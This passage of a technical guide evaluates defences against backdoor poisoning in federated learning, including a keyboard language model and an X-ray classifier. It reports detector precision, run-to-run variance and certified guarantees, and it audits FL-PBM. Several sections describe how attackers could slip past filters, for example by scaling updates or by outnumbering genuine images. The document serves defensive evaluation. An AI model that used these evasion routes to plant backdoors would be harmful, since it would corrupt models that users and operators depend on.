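They calculate precision and recall only in rounds with at least one attacker, where flagging updates at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1%, much worse than random. It mostly removed honest updates and kept the malicious ones, which increases the attacker's weight in the average. If a round has one attacker among ten clients and the filter removes four honest ones, the attacker's weight rises from a tenth to a sixth. This may be why the backdoor did better under FLAME than under plain averaging.

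FLDetector has the same precision and recall against all five attacks in the benchmark, from the weakest to the strongest. This would happen if it had removed the same five clients each time, two of them attackers. Picking five of the 100 clients at random would catch at least two of the ten attackers about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that FLDetector detects anything here. On handwriting, its precision was between 10.5% and 10.6%, about the same as flagging clients at random.

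Multi-Krum's precision always equals its recall because Dao and colleagues set the number of updates it discards to the number of malicious ones, so for each malicious update it misses, it discards an honest one. With the setting suggested earlier for the keyboard, which allows for 90 attackers, Multi-Krum would discard at least 183 updates each round. Its precision could not exceed 36% if 1% of phones were malicious, or about 0.4% if 0.01% were.

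A filter with low precision can still be acceptable. Losing 183 of 6,500 updates at random would hardly slow training. Low precision matters much more if the filter bans the clients it flags, as FLDetector does, or keeps flagging the same kind of user.

Banning clients can even help the attacker. When Khan and colleagues ran their evasive untargeted attack on MNIST, with the slow FedSGD method and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed every attacker and removed 45% of the honest clients. In a federation of 100 clients, that leaves 44 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, so the attackers' share rises from 20% to 31%.

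Better detection also doesn't always mean a lower ASR. In Lian and colleagues' backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME admitted 22% of malicious updates and FLTrust admitted 64%, yet the ASR was higher with FLAME (27.7%) than with FLTrust (20.6%). FLTrust reduces the influence of updates it only partly trusts, which a count of admitted updates doesn't reflect.

### Who bears the false alarms

Many filters treat unusual updates as a sign of an attack, but honest clients with unusual data send them too. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with rare data, particularly members of minority groups. The survey doesn't report how often this happens, but it could plausibly happen with any rule that compares clients with one another.

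Average accuracy is a poor way to detect the harm from discarding honest updates. In BackFed's runs without attackers, FLAME discarded 39.3% of honest updates and still reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. DeepSight discarded 25.6% and reached 73.7%. These small losses could mean that the discarded updates were interchangeable with the rest, or that a few clients lost much more accuracy than the average. BackFed doesn't report results for individual clients, so readers can't tell which.

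Suppose 5% of keyboard users write in a regional dialect, and a filter wrongly discards 5% of honest updates. If the discarded updates are all the ones from dialect speakers, the model learns nothing from this group. If its accuracy for the group then falls by ten points, average accuracy over all users falls by only half a point.

Khan and colleagues measured accuracy for individual clients, though with untargeted attacks. On FEMNIST with the trimmed mean, the shared model's accuracy was 82% without an attack and 66% with one. Accuracy varied a lot between clients in both cases. Without an attack it centred on the overall figure, but under attack most clients fell below it. They don't explain how this is possible, but the overall figure may count every test image equally, which would give more weight to people who wrote more characters.

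FedRecover relies on a list of attackers, and its results depend on how accurate that list is. In tests with an accurate list, it raised the attacked model's accuracy from 66% to 74%. When the list missed half the attackers and wrongly included half the honest clients, every client ended up with accuracy below the original 66%.

Averages can hide losses for whole classes too. In Khan and colleagues' untargeted attack on unbalanced CIFAR-10 data, with one common class and nine rare ones, overall accuracy hid how badly the model did on rare images:

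| Accuracy with unbalanced data | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 68% | 48% |
| The common class | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Average over the ten classes | 52% | 27% |
| Average over the nine rare classes (calculated from the two rows above) | 48% | 23% |

Overall accuracy can be 68% only if the common class also dominates the test images. An evaluator who gives the test set the same class frequencies as the deployment, which seems realistic, will therefore get an overall accuracy that depends little on how well the model classifies rare classes.

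These untargeted results can't show how a backdoor would affect each client, since a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. But the same measurements can help identify which clients a defence harms. The evaluator can run the defence without attackers, record how often it discards or shortens each honest client's updates, and compare each client's accuracy with the undefended run. For the keyboard, grouping the Stack Overflow users by how rare their vocabulary is would help. If Multi-Krum discards 3% of updates overall but 40% of those from the tenth of users with the rarest vocabulary, the operator should know this before deploying it. The norm bound probably harms these users less, because it shortens a long update but still uses it.

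### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently, because it is random which clients hold which data, which of them are malicious and when the server picks them. In one configuration on MNIST, Lian and colleagues ran a split-trigger backdoor with five seeds and report an ASR of 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, a deviation that large means the runs were near the extremes. For example, two runs at about 90% and three near zero would produce almost exactly these figures. The attack therefore probably either worked or failed in each run, with no run close to the 36% average.

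For results like these, the evaluator should list every run or report how many exceeded a set limit. Reporting only the best run is also misleading. One attack paper in Lian and colleagues' review reports an attack success rate of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds, but that was the best of three runs.

Even low backdoor success rates can vary a lot in relative terms. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* reports a rate under the robust learning rate defence of 0.48% ± 0.64 on moderately uneven data and 3.62% ± 2.88 on more uneven data. It concludes that data distribution can substantially weaken a defended model. The difference between the two rates points that way, but it is about as large as the larger spread, so the conclusion needs enough runs to support it. An operator would probably accept either rate if it held in every run.

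Pairing makes differences easier to see. In a paired test, the defended and undefended runs share the same clients, data, attackers and sampling sequence, so a lucky draw for the attacker affects both. For two results $X$ and $Y$, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The more the two results rise and fall together, the larger the last term and the less noisy the comparison. In Lian and colleagues' paired runs with forced participation on CIFAR-10, the ASR after 100 honest rounds was 15.8% ± 10.8 with one attacker and 32.0% ± 12.7 with four. Those ranges overlap, but in every pair the ASR was higher with four attackers, by 8.2 to 29.2 points.

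If the change made no difference, all five pairs would still differ in the same direction with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$, just above the usual 5% threshold. With six pairs, the probability would fall to about 3%. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are few, and report ranges and directions instead of claiming statistical significance.

### How many runs a low ASR needs

It takes more runs to show that a defence rarely fails than to show that it helps on average. The evaluator should first define failure, for example as an ASR above 10% in any of the last 30 rounds. If the true chance of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

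$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five successful runs, a typical number for a careful paper, don't rule out that the defence fails almost half the time. If one run fails, the evaluator needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support the claim that the defence fails at most 5% of the time.

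More test images can't replace more runs. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, enough to measure one model's ASR of 10% to within about 0.6 points. That margin applies only to that model, not to what another run would produce. Successive rounds don't count as independent runs either, because each round starts from the previous round's model.

Running every combination of defence, attack and attacker share 59 times would take a lot of computing time. The evaluator can use three to five runs to discard defences that clearly fail, then use the remaining time to test the one or two defences the operator might adopt against the strongest attack from the tuning runs. Starting all the runs from one saved clean model would save more time, but the result would apply only to that model, so using a handful of starting models is a reasonable compromise.

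Evaluators should also count crashed runs. Lian and colleagues report that 490 of the 510 runs in their main experiment finished. If a run crashes because the defence made training unstable, the evaluator should record it as a failure of the defence, since the operator would have no usable model.

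## Judging whether a result carries over to a deployment

A defence can keep the attack success rate (ASR) low in 59 simulated runs and still fail in deployment, because any error in the simulation affects every run. The evaluator's last task is to decide which parts of the result apply to the deployment. To do this, the evaluator writes down a claim, lists the conditions it depends on, and marks each condition as supported, contradicted or untested.

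### Stating the claim and testing its assumption

The claim "the norm bound works" is too vague to test. For the keyboard, a claim specific enough to test would be: "If at most 1% of phones are malicious and the server can measure every update, limiting each update to 1.5 times the median length keeps the ASR below 10% in the last 30 rounds, in at least 95% of runs, for trigger phrases that at least 5% of users type."

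The evaluator then names the assumption the defence depends on. Multi-Krum relies on malicious updates lying further from their neighbours than honest updates do from theirs. The norm bound relies on honest training to undo whatever a malicious update within the bound adds.

A defence's assumptions can hold in one part of training and fail in another. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) let an attacker take part throughout training and recorded how many malicious updates two detectors caught. BackdoorIndicator missed the early ones, and the backdoor reached 40% success before detection stabilised. FreqFed caught about 80% in the first 100 rounds, then fewer as poisoned models came to resemble benign ones. Dai and colleagues were introducing a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for failures. Still, a short test would favour FreqFed if run early in training and BackdoorIndicator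 if run late.

For a defence that scores updates, the evaluator can test the assumption directly by computing

$$A = \Pr\left(s_{\text{malicious}} > s_{\text{honest}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the defence's suspicion score for a randomly chosen update of each kind. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the score is no better than a coin toss. For Multi-Krum on the keyboard, the evaluator would compute $A$ on the Stack Overflow users early, midway and late in training. (With very few attackers, even a high $A$ can leave most flagged updates honest.)

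The ASR can't replace this check. Lian and colleagues ran the same defences on three datasets, with four malicious clients out of 100 using a complete patch trigger:

| Dataset | Malicious updates that FLAME admitted | ASR with FLAME | ASR with clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19% | 1.7% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 27.7% | 71.5% |

FLAME let through about a fifth of the malicious updates on both datasets. These updates had no effect on digits, where the backdoor success rate was 0.1%, but on CIFAR-10 they produced a backdoor that worked more than a quarter of the time. The networks and the attackers' training settings also differed, so the dataset may not be the only cause. Seen alone, the digits result would make the filter look successful, even though it filtered no better there than on CIFAR-10.

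### Changing conditions separately and together

The evaluator starts from the simulation that best matches the deployment and changes one condition at a time to another plausible value. For the keyboard, this could mean 1% malicious phones instead of 0.01%, a rare trigger phrase instead of a common one, or recorded phone availability instead of uniform sampling. Paired runs show which changes affect the result.

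Testing each change separately can't show how conditions interact. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Lian and colleagues, splitting a compact trigger among four attackers lowered the attack success rate, measured after 100 honest rounds, by 9.6 points. Moving the trigger's pieces to the corners of the image, without splitting it among attackers, raised the rate by 2.3 points. Adding these effects predicts that both changes together would lower the rate by 7.3 points, but they raised it by 18.9 points.

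Six conditions with two values each give 64 combinations, which is too many to run 59 times each. It takes fewer runs to test each of the six changes alone, then all the values that hurt the defence together, then a handful of random combinations. The random combinations are meant to catch a change that looked harmless alone but weakens the defence when combined with others.

### Keeping some attacks out of tuning

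Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good settings of a defence, each with an average ASR of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. With one run per setting, the best will show an ASR of about 1%. Rerunning the best setting with new random seeds would reveal this luck, but it wouldn't reveal that a setting fits one particular attack, such as a noise level just high enough to blur a certain patch.

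The evaluator should therefore keep at least one whole attack and one dataset out of tuning. The held-back attack and dataset should be of a different type from those used for tuning, since a second fixed phrase would test almost nothing new. For the keyboard, the evaluator could choose the norm limit using a fixed phrase on Stack Overflow, then freeze the limit and test it with the rare phrases and on the Reddit data. Only the adaptive attacker may tune against the frozen defence, adjusting its attack for as long as its budget allows. If the evaluator changes the defence after seeing these results, the attacks no longer count as held back, and the next test needs new ones.

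### Simple benchmarks as a worst case

Researchers sometimes defend an unrealistic test by arguing that it is harsher than reality. *FedSV* (2025), a defence paper focused on backdoors, includes attackers with full knowledge of some clients' data and models. The paper describes this scenario as an extreme case that is difficult to combat, though one with limited applicability in practice.

The argument is valid under two requirements. Let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ measure how hard each condition makes things for the defence. If making any condition harder never lowers the ASR, then

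$$c_i^{\text{test}} \ge c_i^{\text{deployment}} \ \text{for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{deployment}} \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{test}}$$

The typical simulation fails the part about "every $i$". It has far too many attackers for a keyboard, which is harder than reality, but its honest clients are too alike, its trigger is a standard patch and its attacker ignores the defence, all of which are easier. There is no way to tell from the result which errors were larger. In the three-dataset comparison, the malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 images on MNIST and only five of every 64 on CIFAR-10, yet the attack with fewer poisoned images did far better against FLAME. (The CIFAR-10 attackers did train for longer, six passes instead of two.)

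The other requirement, that a harder condition never helps the defence, can also fail. FoolsGold, for example, may detect ten similar attackers more easily than one. The ranking of Krum and trimmed mean also reverses when the attack schedule changes.

A defence that withstands an exaggerated attacker in testing should also hold up in deployment, provided the test otherwise matches the deployment's data, model and round size and a weaker attacker wouldn't do better. A defence that fails against a fixed trigger patch, with few attackers and nearly identical clients, has little chance in a harder setting, so simple benchmarks are better suited to rejecting defences than to approving them.

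### What a certified guarantee promises

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks that nobody has tried. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was the first framework to provide such a proof against backdoors in ordinary federated training. In each round, the server averages the updates, shrinks the combined model's parameter vector if its length exceeds $\rho_t$, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and classifies each input by a vote among them.

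The guarantee concerns one input at a time. The vote gives the same answer as it would if no attack had happened, as long as the trigger changes the attackers' training examples by a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ smaller than

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)\sigma^2}{2RL^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(w_i\gamma_i\tau_i\eta_i r_i\right)^2\,\prod_{t=t_a+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\right)}}$$

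Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. There are $R$ attackers. Attacker $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the average, multiplies its update by $\gamma_i$, takes $\tau_i$ training steps with learning rate $\eta_i$, and poisons a share $r_i$ of each batch. $L$ limits how fast the training gradient can change when the data change. The attack happens in round $t_a$ of $T$, $\sigma$ is the noise in that round, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

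In the settings that Xie and colleagues used for MNIST, one of 20 clients attacks, with $w = 0.05$, $\gamma = 10$, $\tau = 30$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$. The noise is 0.01 and $L^2$ is 17. If the leading class has at least 70% of the votes and the runner-up at most 10%, the radius is about 1.29. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a distance of 1 and turning two white is 1.41, so the certificate covers one such change but not two. Even a unanimous vote, after the allowance for having only 1,000 copies, gives a radius of about 1.99, just short of the distance of 2 for four white pixels. The trigger in their experiments had a length of 0.1, which is equivalent to changing four pixels by 0.05 each.

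The attacker chooses most of the quantities in the formula. Scaling the update by $\gamma = 100$ instead of 10 reduces the radius to 0.13. CRFL limits the length of the combined model but not of each update, so it does not stop the attacker from using a larger $\gamma$.

The radii in the experiments also don't account for changed labels, which most backdoors need. Xie and colleagues derive $L$ for two examples with different images and the same label, though they say their method can extend to changed labels. If the software codes a label as a one for the right class and zeros for the rest, relabelling an image moves the example a distance of 1.41, which is more than the radius of 1.29 before any trigger is added.

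The proof needs further conditions that the keyboard doesn't meet:

| Condition | Gboard's older system |
|---|---|
| All attackers strike together in one round, then behave honestly | A malicious phone can attack whenever the server picks it |
| Every client trains in every round | The server picks a small share of the phones |
| The training loss is convex and smooth, as in logistic regression | The model is a neural network |
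| Many noisy copies vote on each prediction | A phone would have to run 1,000 models for each suggestion |

Xie and colleagues suggest that their analysis could extend to repeated attacks by treating each attack period in turn. They tested the method only on logistic regression and acknowledge that computing $L$ efficiently for neural networks is an open problem. Published results for CRFL on networks such as ResNet-18 therefore test clipping and noise without a certificate. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, add that certified defences usually reduce accuracy.

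In theory, each honest round after the attack strengthens the certificate by multiplying the denominator by $2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1$, which is below 1. In the MNIST settings, $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ is over 300, so the factor differs from 1 by less than one part in $10^{20{,}000}$. Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a numerical issue, but exact arithmetic wouldn't help either. Lowering the factor to 0.95 would take about 150 times as much noise, which would overwhelm the model.

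Other guarantees have different requirements. Xie and colleagues contrast CRFL with a method by Cao, Jia and Gong, which trains hundreds of models on random subsets of clients and takes a majority vote. If one of 100 clients is malicious and each model is trained on ten clients, about 10% of the models include the attacker. The attacker can at most move those models' votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by about 20 percentage points. Any larger lead is therefore safe, whatever the attacker sends and however often. With ten malicious clients, about 67% of the models include at least one, so no lead is safe.

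*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) offers a clearer way to state such guarantees, though only for ordinary training on one pooled dataset. Its certificate sets four separate limits: how many training examples the attacker changes, how far it changes their features, how far it changes their labels, and how far it changes the test input. The paper certifies combinations of these limits because tolerance for one kind of change can depend on the others. An evaluator can check any certificate against the same four limits. CRFL's experiments specify a limit on feature changes but none on label changes, and they replace the limit on the number of changed examples with assumptions about what each malicious client does.

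### Evidence from the live system

An operator can test a defence on live updates by aggregating as usual and recording which updates the defence would have discarded. Suppose Multi-Krum would discard 5% of the keyboard's updates and at most 1% of all updates are malicious. Then at least 80% of the discarded updates must be honest, even if Multi-Krum catches every attacker. The operator should record totals by language region or length of use instead of naming users, since a list of people with unusual typing is sensitive.

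This trial could also reveal tampering when applied to the norm bound. Honest phones in Gboard's older system clip their own updates, so an update clearly above the limit must come from altered or faulty software. The trial is possible only for the models without secure aggregation, unless the phones attach a proof of each update's length.

A silent trial measures false alarms but not missed attacks, because nobody knows which live updates are malicious. The false-alarm rate can also change once the defence starts discarding updates, because this changes the model and can therefore change later updates.

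To measure missed attacks, the operator needs authorised test clients that send poisoned updates. They should run in an isolated copy of the system, with its own server and model, because a backdoor in the live model would reach users. The copy's honest clients could be company phones that replay Stack Overflow posts. Unlike a simulation, this setup can show, for example, whether the server rejects an overlong update, whether it detects a phone that ignores the timer, and whether a fake phone can join. It is a weaker test of how the defence treats varied honest users, because it includes no such users.

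Finally, the operator can release the model to a small share of users first, keep the previous version ready to restore, and compare results between users of the two versions. Such trials can be large; Apple's two-week trial of its assistant model ran on about 15 million devices. A staged release is good at revealing lost accuracy, including losses for speakers of a dialect if the operator measures them separately. However, it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the attacker can wait for the full release before using the trigger.

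### When a search finds no backdoor

Testing a finished model for a known trigger is easy, but in a deployment the trigger is unknown. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and checking them all at 1,000 per second would take about 32 years. The tester would also have to recognise a wrong answer, and an odd suggestion from a keyboard doesn't prove that someone planted it.

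Search tools don't try every phrase or patch. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a likely trigger, which may not be the attacker's. After Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the real trigger still worked 12 to 58% of the time, and clean accuracy was 5.6 to 9.6 points lower.

How much a clean search should reassure an operator depends on how often the search would find a backdoor that exists. If the operator thought beforehand that the chance of a backdoor was $q$, and the search finds a fraction $d$ of backdoors without raising false alarms, the chance after a clean search is

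$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

With $q = 10\%$, the chance falls only to 8.2% if $d = 20\%$, but to 1.1% if $d = 90\%$. To estimate $d$, one team can plant backdoors in copies of the model and another can search for them without knowing the triggers. The estimate applies only to the kinds of backdoor the first team thought of.

### Auditing FL-PBM for a hospital deployment

The same procedure works on a published paper. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that cleans each client's images before training. The paper names healthcare among the fields at risk, so it is reasonable to compare its tests with an X-ray classifier that a British and a Thai hospital train through FLIP. X-rays are very different from the traffic signs in those tests, and a fleet of cars would be a closer match, but the sources discussed so far document FLIP's set-up better.

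FL-PBM works through the images of one class at a time:

1. It adds a harmless pattern to the images, which is meant to make irregularities easier to see.
2. It reduces each image to a few numbers that capture the largest differences between images, a method called principal component analysis.
3. It fits two clusters to these numbers and treats the larger as clean and the smaller as suspicious. It accepts the split only if a standard separation score, which is at most 1, exceeds 0.9.
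4. It takes the harmless pattern out again, deletes the suspicious images and looks for the area that they have in common.
5. It blurs that area in the remaining images that are most like the deleted ones.

The defence that Wehbi and colleagues tested assumes that poisoned images are distinguishable from clean ones with the same label and are outnumbered by them. The tests used the ten largest classes of a German and a Belgian traffic-sign dataset. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle with five-pixel sides, placed in a corner of the image. There were 100 clients. In every round, 30% of the selected clients were malicious, and they poisoned 30 to 70% of the images in a source class. In the tests with unevenly distributed data, each client held three to six classes of German signs, or three or four of Belgian ones.

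After 200 rounds, the attack success rate was about 5% or lower in all eight settings, including the four with uneven data, while plain averaging often left it at 90 to 100%. The abstract says clean accuracy stayed above 90% in most experiments, which is generous because it ended at roughly 86 to 90% in all four uneven settings. The comparison with RDFL, a rival defence, is weak in one uneven setting. RDFL's clean accuracy there was about 32% at round 100, when plain averaging had reached 90%, which suggests that RDFL was badly tuned for that data.

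| Condition | In the paper's tests | X-ray classifier on FLIP | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server sees no individual updates | Clients filter their own data | Possible if the hospitals want it | Supported by the design |
| Type of image | Traffic signs | X-rays | Untested |
| Trigger | Faint triangle in a corner | Any mark that staff could add | Untested |
| Attacker knows the filter | No such attack reported | Likely, as members share software | Untested |
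| Attacker controls the local machine or training code | Trusted hardware assumed to protect the filter | Possible | Untested |
| Honest images wrongly deleted | Not reported | Likely to vary by scanner | Untested |
| Training stops early | ASR near zero in some settings, but only "below 40%" in one | Perhaps after ten rounds | Contradicted in some settings |

The share of malicious clients matters less for FL-PBM than for most defences. FL-PBM cleans each client's data separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority of hospitals and may still work if one of two hospitals is malicious.

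The filter needs most of the images in each class to be genuine. Suppose a malicious client has 150 genuine images of the target class. If it relabels 105 images from another class as the target class, the poisoned images are the minority and the filter can delete them. If it relabels 210, the filter would treat the poisoned images as clean and delete the genuine ones. A client with no genuine images of the target class is an even harder case. This can't have arisen in the evenly divided tests, where every client held images of all ten classes. In the uneven tests, many clients lacked any given class, and Wehbi and colleagues don't say whether the malicious clients held genuine images of the target class.

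Honest data can form two clusters for reasons unrelated to an attack. A hospital may take most X-rays on a fixed machine and some on a portable one, which staff often use for patients too ill to move. If the two kinds of image separate cleanly, FL-PBM would delete the smaller group, and the model would learn less about the sickest patients. Testing clean accuracy on traffic signs can't show whether this would happen. The hospitals could check with little effort by running the filter on their existing X-rays without deleting anything and asking a radiologist to look at the images it would have removed.

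The trusted hardware needs to protect training as well as the filter. Otherwise, whoever controls the machine can ignore the cleaned set and train on the original poisoned images. The paper places the filter in trusted hardware but doesn't say that training runs there too, and it doesn't describe using such hardware in its experiments. In FLIP, a researcher could also bypass the filter by submitting harmful training code.

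Some of the paper's wording, such as "attack-agnostic", claims more than these tests support. The paper reports no repeated runs and no run without attackers, and it omits the blur settings and how its designers chose them. The evidence shows that FL-PBM reduced the success rate of a faint corner-triangle backdoor to about 5% or less after 200 rounds, with clean accuracy of roughly 86 to 97%. This result applies to ten common classes of traffic sign, a small network, 100 simulated clients, and attackers who poisoned only their data and did not adapt to the filter.
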